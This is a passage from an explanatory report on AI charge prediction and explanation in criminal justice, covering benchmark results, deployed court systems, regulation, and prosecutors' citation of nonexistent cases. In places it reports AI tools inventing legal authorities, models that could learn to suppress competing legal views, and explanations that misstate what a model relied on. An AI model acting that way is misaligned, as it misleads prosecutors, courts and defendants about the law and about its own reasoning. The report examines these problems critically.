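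The consistency scores that Kang and colleagues use would not reveal an omitted charge, and they can even favour the omission. Suppose a man steals a phone and, in a separate incident, injures a neighbour. A simple statistical model estimates which article fits the facts, and gives theft a probability of 0.6 and intentional injury 0.4. The score for the step from facts to articles is the average probability of the articles that the explanation cites:

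both articles: (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5

theft only: 0.6 / 1 = 0.6

The probabilities of all articles add up to 1, so this average cannot exceed 0.5 when an explanation cites two articles. Both versions get a perfect score for the step from article to charge, since each article matches its own charge. The explanation that ignores the injured neighbour therefore looks more consistent than the complete one.

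During training, another reward discourages leaving out charges. It multiplies the share of predicted charges that are correct by the share of correct charges that the model found. Naming only one of two correct charges gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while naming both gives 1. This reward has more weight than consistency, but calculating it requires the court's decision. A prosecutor with a new case would have only the consistency scores, which would not show that a charge was missing.

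### Finding errors planted in judgments

Another model could check the explanation for mistakes. In *AR-BENCH* (January 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, each with one defendant. They altered some to contain an error in the charge, the prison term or the fine. The charge errors were either a similar but wrong charge or a missing charge in a case that required several.

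Each of 14 models had to decide whether a judgment contained an error, name the type, and write a correction. These are macro-F1 scores for some of them:

| Model | Detecting the error | Naming the type | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.880 | 0.945 | 0.644 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.868 | 0.932 | 0.631 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.831 | 0.906 | 0.666 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.811 | 0.891 | 0.447 |
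| Farui-Plus | 0.473 | 0.637 | 0.413 |
| LawLLM-7B | 0.250 | 0.342 | 0.312 |

The general models were fairly good at noticing errors but much worse at correcting them. The two specialised legal models, Farui-Plus and LawLLM-7B, came last on all three tasks. Newer models would probably do better, since even the best of those tested are about a year old.

Models corrected wrong charges well but struggled with omitted ones. That makes sense, because a reviewer can compare a wrong charge with the facts, but to find a missing one, the reviewer has to reread the description and check whether the charges cover every act.

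A charge prediction system could also be used to review judgments, by comparing its prediction with the charge in each judgment. Li and colleagues tried three older systems. One, LADAN, predicted the right charge in 93.7% of cases, but its macro-F1 was only 0.52, compared with 0.82 on its usual dataset. Li and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to misjudge rare offences, which such systems have had little chance to learn. Another system, NeurJudge, did much better, with a macro-F1 of 0.84.

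Flawed reasoning did not seem to mislead the reviewing model. When Qwen3-Max received only the facts and the altered decision, it judged correctly whether there was an error in 91.8% of cases. Accuracy rose to 94.6% when the altered reasoning was added, which may be because even flawed reasoning can list facts that conflict with the decision. With the original, correct reasoning, it was 97.1%. Adding the text of the relevant articles lowered accuracy by one or two points, possibly because the articles are long and contain much that is irrelevant to the case.

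However, these are all errors in the outcome. AR-Bench does not include judgments that reach the right charge, sentence and fine through a bad argument. Li's possibly invented surrender would count as an error only if it moved the sentence outside the proper range, and the unsupported inference about his intent would not count. High scores on AR-Bench are therefore weak evidence that a model can check whether the facts satisfy the statutory elements.

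### One reading of a disputed term

Some explanations are misleading even though every fact and citation in them is correct. In the ATRIE test case about a theft from a woman who sold sex at home, a language model gave opposite answers on whether the home was a dwelling, depending on whether it had read an interpretation based on past judgments. If the stolen property was worth too little for ordinary theft, the answer could decide whether there was a crime. The model gave a clear reason each time, and a reader who saw only one answer would not know that a lawyer could argue the other.

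Benchmarks can encourage models to omit such disputes. The checklists in LexAgentHallu include a field for the position that an answer must take, such as the prevailing doctrine, and another for competing positions to avoid. This suits exam questions with an official answer, and it helps to catch answers that switch between theories halfway through an argument. But a model trained to satisfy these checklists could learn to leave out the minority view, which may be the defence's best argument.

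Zhou and colleagues also found that models often mix up legal positions in the same answers where they confuse the rank of legal sources. This pair had a lift of 7.07, the strongest link they report between different groups of errors. A similar mistake would be serious for "violence" in the robbery article, because the main scholarly view requires a danger to life or health, while a court accepted locking a victim in a room. An explanation that presented the scholarly view as settled law would rule out the court's reading without mentioning it. The charge might still be robbery, because Article 263 also covers "other means", but the defence would need to know which ground the prosecution was relying on.

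A better explanation would include the reading of the statutory element being applied and the authority that supports it. It would also give the strongest competing reading and show whether that reading would change the charge. This takes only a few more sentences, and most elements in most cases would not need them.

### Whether human readers notice

Li and colleagues compared people with Qwen3-Max on 150 of their samples, giving both the same material. People scored 1.00 for naming the type of error and 0.70 for correcting it, while the model scored 0.92 and 0.54. People still made many mistakes when correcting a judgment, even when told that it contained an error.

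The detection scores, 0.495 for people and 0.485 for the model, are harder to interpret. If all 150 samples contained errors, the score for correct judgments would be zero and macro-F1 could not exceed 0.5, so a score of 0.495 would mean people found nearly every error. But random guesses on an evenly mixed sample would also score about 0.5. The perfect score for naming the error type makes it more likely that all the samples contained errors, although such a sample cannot be used to measure how often people raise false alarms.

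These people were also looking for errors, which a busy prosecutor may not do when given a suggested charge with a plausible explanation. Neither AR-Bench nor the expert study by Kang and colleagues measured how often such a reader accepts the wrong charge. Researchers could give two groups of lawyers the same case file, and give only one group a convincing explanation for a wrong charge. The difference in how many chose that charge would be the effect of the explanation. Omitted charges would be a particularly useful test, because an explanation can omit a charge without containing a false statement, and a lawyer could discover the omission only by going back to the facts.

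## Use by prosecutors and courts

Going back to the facts matters most in offices that already use AI in criminal cases. China has probably gone furthest in building such tools, but most of the documented ones check evidence, find similar cases or draft documents. Few suggest a charge, and public accounts of those few rarely include how often prosecutors accept the suggestion.

### Systems in use and systems announced

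Shanghai's 206 System is the best-documented system for criminal cases in China. The city's High People's Court began building it in 2017 with iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. It lists the evidence that different types of case require and warns the user when an item is missing or two items conflict. In January 2019, a Shanghai court used the system in a public trial to find and display evidence as participants referred to it. A warning that a file has no report on the weapon is much easier to check than a predicted charge, because the user can open the file and look.

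Researchers tested a program that comes closer to charge prediction with the prosecution office in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. In December 2021 the South China Morning Post reported that the program could identify a charge from a written case description with 97% accuracy, but it covered only eight common offences, including theft, fraud and dangerous driving. The report described a test and is not evidence that anyone in Pudong has faced a charge because of the program's output. Other media soon called the program an AI prosecutor.

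Newer Chinese systems use large language models. In 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began using one for tasks from filing a case to drafting the judgment. The same year, the Supreme People's Court announced Faxin, a national legal model for others to build on, but the announcement doesn't establish that judges use it to choose charges. Drafting tools still matter to the explanation of charges, because a judgment may contain reasons generated by the tool and a reader can't tell which sentences the judge wrote.

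The known systems outside China have less to do with criminal charges. From 2017, the Buenos Aires city prosecution office used a program called Prometea to draft opinions, mainly in repetitive administrative cases. India's Supreme Court presented a research tool called SUPACE in 2021, but the government still described it as experimental years later. In March 2026, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County said it was taking part in a pilot in which AI helps judges write decisions in some cases, according to the government technology news site GovTech. The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters mentions another pilot in Riverside County.

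Two recent incidents show more about checking than any of these launches do. In both, prosecutors relied on legal authorities that did not exist. They had used general-purpose AI in at least one of the incidents, and neither involved a charge prediction system.

### A decision to prosecute a child in England

The English incident led to the High Court's judgment in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, EWHC 2778 (Admin), of 29 October 2026. LYC is a boy charged with rape over an alleged offence when he was 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to charge him in October 2025, and his solicitors later asked for a review. A senior prosecutor decided to continue the case and recorded her reasons. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that this record referred three times to a 2024 authority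 called *R v J*. Both sides now agree that no such decision exists.

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the dates from the judgment. The prosecutor made her decision on 21 April 2026, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed it on 27 April. The CPS sent the record to the defence on 7 October. By 15 October the prosecutor had signed a witness statement that called the citation an error. The false case therefore went undetected for more than five months, including when the decision was confirmed, and was discovered about a week after the defence could read the record. It isn't clear whether the Chief Crown Prosecutor looked up any citations, but a search for this one on an official database would not have found it.

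The prosecutor explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision confirming that children aged 10 to 13 no longer have a special defence based on their age. LYC's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in her record were not in that case either, were wrong in law and contradicted CPS guidance.

The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. They asked whether any principle in the record was wrong in law, whatever its supposed source. LYC's barrister accepted that several principles were uncontroversial, and the judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others. They dismissed LYC's challenge.

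This is a sensible way to review whether a decision was lawful, but it would work poorly for grading an explanation, because a reader who tried to check those principles in *R v J* would have found nothing.

The judges did not say how the citation got into the record, so the evidence that AI was involved comes from a press report. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported on 3 November that it understood the case to have come from an AI response to an internet search. The CPS told the newspaper that the error arose from online legal research.

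A prosecutor's duty to check research is much the same whatever its source. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments. The court compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or for information from an internet search.

The CPS also cited false authorities in an extradition appeal. It accepted that generative AI might have been the immediate source but argued that the "operative cause" was a human failure to verify, the Law Gazette reports. Junior counsel had questioned the citations internally shortly before the other side did. Managers then reviewed 78 of the same lawyer's cases and found no similar problems, according to Legal Futures. The review offers some reassurance about that lawyer, but it wouldn't have uncovered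 the citation in LYC's file, which a different part of the service produced.

### Four felony cases in Nevada County, California

A larger incident occurred in the United States. In *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, Santina, White and colleagues (2026) list at least six briefs with fabricated authority that the Nevada County District Attorney's Office filed in four cases. They represent Kyle Kjoller, one of the defendants, so this is an opponent's account, but the office has conceded the main point.

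In one brief, prosecutors asked a court to refuse a defendant's request for mental health treatment instead of prosecution. They cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions, but according to the defence lawyers, only one of them existed and was cited accurately throughout. In another brief, prosecutors urged an appeal court to keep Kjoller in jail before his trial, citing three cases that don't exist. The citation numbers belong to real cases about an arbitration clause, insurance against uninsured drivers, and whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon.

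On 28 August 2025, a trial judge told the office's second-in-command about false citations in the first known brief. The office says it immediately told its prosecutors not to rely on AI in their legal work. A week later, on 4 September, it filed the Kjoller brief, which also contained errors.

The explanations changed over time. The prosecutor who wrote most of the briefs first gave causes other than AI, such as having too many browser tabs open and using quotation marks where she meant to use italics. In an early public statement, the Nevada County District Attorney's Office acknowledged AI errors in a single filing. In February 2026 it conceded that the citations in the four cases bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations. According to CalMatters, the prosecutor has since said in a sworn declaration that she used generative AI to edit documents and didn't know it could insert nonexistent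 cases. She also says that her supervisor stopped her from reporting the mistakes to the court immediately. She still can't say with certainty which errors came from AI and which from her own drafting.

The Court of Appeal twice refused to impose sanctions but ordered a new bail hearing for Kjoller, according to the ABA Journal. The California Supreme Court then sent the case back and, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, required the lower court to order the office to show why it should not face sanctions. In August 2026, CalMatters reported that the appeal court had appointed a judge to investigate. Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, a page by Kjoller's lawyers, describes only an announced intention to appoint a referee, who would take evidence and make findings. The court had not yet decided whether anyone should be sanctioned.

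The number of other briefs with errors is also unclear. The office reviewed 18 months of its filings and reported only minor citation issues outside the four cases, but Santina and colleagues object that the office has not explained how it did the review or sorted the errors. The California Public Defenders Association argues that prosecutors need a stronger deterrent because their mistakes are less likely to be discovered.

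Looking up the citation would have exposed *R v J*, but the errors in Nevada County required further checks. A program that tested only whether a citation number exists would have missed the error in the butter-knife case, which comparing the number with the case name would have caught. The briefs also cited real cases for rules they don't contain, and someone would have to read the decisions to catch those errors. Explanations of charges need the same checks because they can also cite a real article and get the rule wrong.

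### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for this kind of system. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judicial authority "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to a set of facts. A program that suggests a charge to a judge fits that description well. The recitals add that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

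It is less clear how the Act classifies charge prediction tools used by prosecutors. Its separate list for law enforcement includes tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, for example, but not tools that suggest charges. Such a tool might still count as high-risk in a country that treats prosecutors as a judicial authority. A developer could also try to use the exemption for systems that only perform a preparatory task. These readings are inferences from the text, and courts have not yet settled them.

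Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output contributes to a decision with legal effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements (in the everyday sense) of the decision. A court could probably comply by disclosing that the judge consulted a charge prediction system and giving the judge's own reasons. The article doesn't clearly require an explanation of why the system predicted the charge, so a defendant could receive everything Article 86 requires and still not know whether the model had relied on the word "knife".

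The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts in December 2022. Its central rule, in translation, is that AI "must not replace judges in deciding cases", however far the technology develops. Judges may use the output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the decision. Responsible bodies must also be able to review the reasoning of systems that assist with judgments in a way that makes it explainable, testable and verifiable, which is close to a requirement that explanations be faithful. However, the explanation goes to the bodies that supervise the system, and defendants get no matching right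 to see it. The opinion applies to courts, but the charge normally originates with the prosecution.

Individual high courts in India have started to write their own rules on AI. The Kerala High Court's July 2025 policy for district courts forbids judges to use AI to reach findings, grant relief or decide cases "under any circumstances". It allows approved tools for other work and requires courts to record each use for audit, including the tool used and how a person verified the result. Using a charge prediction as a finding would breach this policy. A tool that only located the relevant passages might be allowed, although choosing which facts to show a judge also influences the result.

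The CPS told the Guardian, in a statement that Bot Mutiny reproduces, that its policy keeps AI out of legal decisions and that "there must be human checks for accuracy". LYC's case shows how much the effect of such a policy depends on what counts as using AI. A prosecutor who types a question into a search engine may not think of the summary at the top of the page as AI, so she can break the policy without noticing. The Nevada County office told its lawyers to "independently verify every citation and authority". This instruction is better because it applies wherever the citation came from.

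English rules on AI in criminal cases are still developing. The complainant in a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court had used AI to help her prepare. In an appeal about the trial, the judges suggested that police chiefs, the CPS and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate AI in criminal proceedings, the Law Gazette reports.

### Explanations after the fact and due process

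All of these rules leave the decision to a person, which is also the usual answer to the due-process objection that Branting raised in 2020. He had in mind methods such as LIME, which explains a prediction after the model has made it. LIME deletes many combinations of words from the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The words with the largest weights in the simple model become the explanation. But the simple model only approximates the original model and can do so poorly.

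Suppose LIME highlights "pulled off" and "necklace" for a prediction of robbery, but the model relied mainly on a sentence in which the prosecution calls the defendant violent. The defence lawyer would focus on how the necklace came off and have no reason to challenge that sentence, because the explanation left it out. With no explanation, the defendant would at least know that the basis of the prediction was unknown.

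Branting's own solution is to split the prediction into two steps. One model reads the text and decides which factual features are present, and another predicts the outcome from those features alone. His team's system for disputes over internet domain names had a separate model for each of 46 features, such as whether the domain name contains the whole of the complainant's trademark. Listing the features therefore accurately shows what the second step relied on. The first step is still opaque, so a user would know that a predicted criminal charge relied on a finding of violence, but not why the system had found violence.

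The reply to the objection is that adjudicators still make the decisions and, as Branting himself notes, have to justify each one whether or not a tool helped them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about COMPAS, a risk score whose developer kept its weighting secret. The court still upheld the sentence because the score had not determined it, and held that judges who use such scores must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. On this view it doesn't matter much whether the machine's explanation is faithful, since the defendant can challenge the judge's reasons instead.

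This works fairly well for a reasoned judgment that a higher court can review. People can also form their reasons after deciding, and nobody can inspect what really moved a judge. Courts accept this because they test whether the stated reasons support the result. The judges in LYC's case did that when they set aside the question of where the principles came from.

This reply works less well for charging decisions. Prosecutors don't normally publish their reasons, and LYC's lawyers saw the record only months after the decision, when his court challenge was already under way. In China, most defendants now plead guilty under a procedure that offers leniency in return, so many charges are never seriously contested. The reply also depends on the human reasons being independent of the system. If a prosecutor accepts a charge from a system and signs the reasons it drafted, those reasons are only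 formally hers. Requiring human reasons can't by itself reveal this. Keeping the system's original output would help, because a reviewer could compare it with what the prosecutor signed.

### A record that someone else can check

A more useful explanation would let another lawyer check each step without trusting the system or the person who used it. The table shows what a record for a robbery charge could look like in the second necklace case if the victim reports a beating and the defendant says that the victim fell. The statements and page numbers are invented.

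| Element | Rule | Fact and location | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Aged 14 or over | No age in the description | None | Not established |
| Object | Property and the victim's person | Gold necklace worth 1,060.91 yuan, page 3; bruises, page 5 | Valuation and medical report | Property met; attack on the person disputed |
| Conduct | Article 263: "by violence, coercion or other methods" | "He hit me and took it", page 2 | Victim's statement; the defendant says the victim fell | Disputed |
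| Mental state | Purpose of illegal possession | The defendant left with the necklace, page 2 | Inferred from the taking | Met if the inference holds |
| Rival charge: forcible seizure | Article 267: a relatively large amount, or repeated seizures | One necklace worth 1,060.91 yuan, page 3 | Valuation | Depends on the provincial minimum |

The last row covers what happens if the court doesn't believe the victim about the beating. An ordinary explanation of a robbery prediction would leave this out. The defence would want to know that forcible seizure may fail too, as would a prosecutor deciding whether to look for a witness.

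None of the rules described above requires such a record. The status column follows Branting's suggestion to show claimants the smallest set of conditions their case fails to meet, so that they know which facts are missing. The Kerala policy's audit is a precedent for recording how someone verified the output. The other columns are inferred from the errors in the two incidents and in the studies discussed earlier.

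Software could do part of the checking by comparing each quoted rule with an official database and each quoted fact with the page cited for it. *R v J* would fail the first check, and an invented surrender would fail the second. A lawyer would still have to decide whether a fact satisfies its element and whether the evidence is believable. The record should also list any act in the file that no charge covers.

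Branting's idea of telling users which facts are missing can help a claimant look for them, but it carries a risk when the user is an investigator. A police officer who reads "violence: disputed" may return to the victim with leading questions. Recording the date and source of each statement would at least show whether an important detail appeared only after the system flagged the issue.

The more practical objection is the time this would take. Chinese prosecutors charged 1.404 million people in 2025, and ten extra minutes per person would add up to 234,000 hours a year. A system could save much of that time by filling in most of the table and leaving the lawyer to check the disputed rows. But the system would then also determine which rows count as disputed, and a lawyer in a hurry would probably skip the ones marked "met". An office could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of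 those rows against the file and recording how often the system was wrong.

The table is also limited because it justifies a charge without explaining how the model arrived at it. The model could have chosen robbery because of the word "necklace" and filled in the rows afterwards. The file should therefore also include the model's version, the exact text it received and its first answer. The defence could then ask an expert to remove the beating from the text and run the model again to see whether the charge changes.
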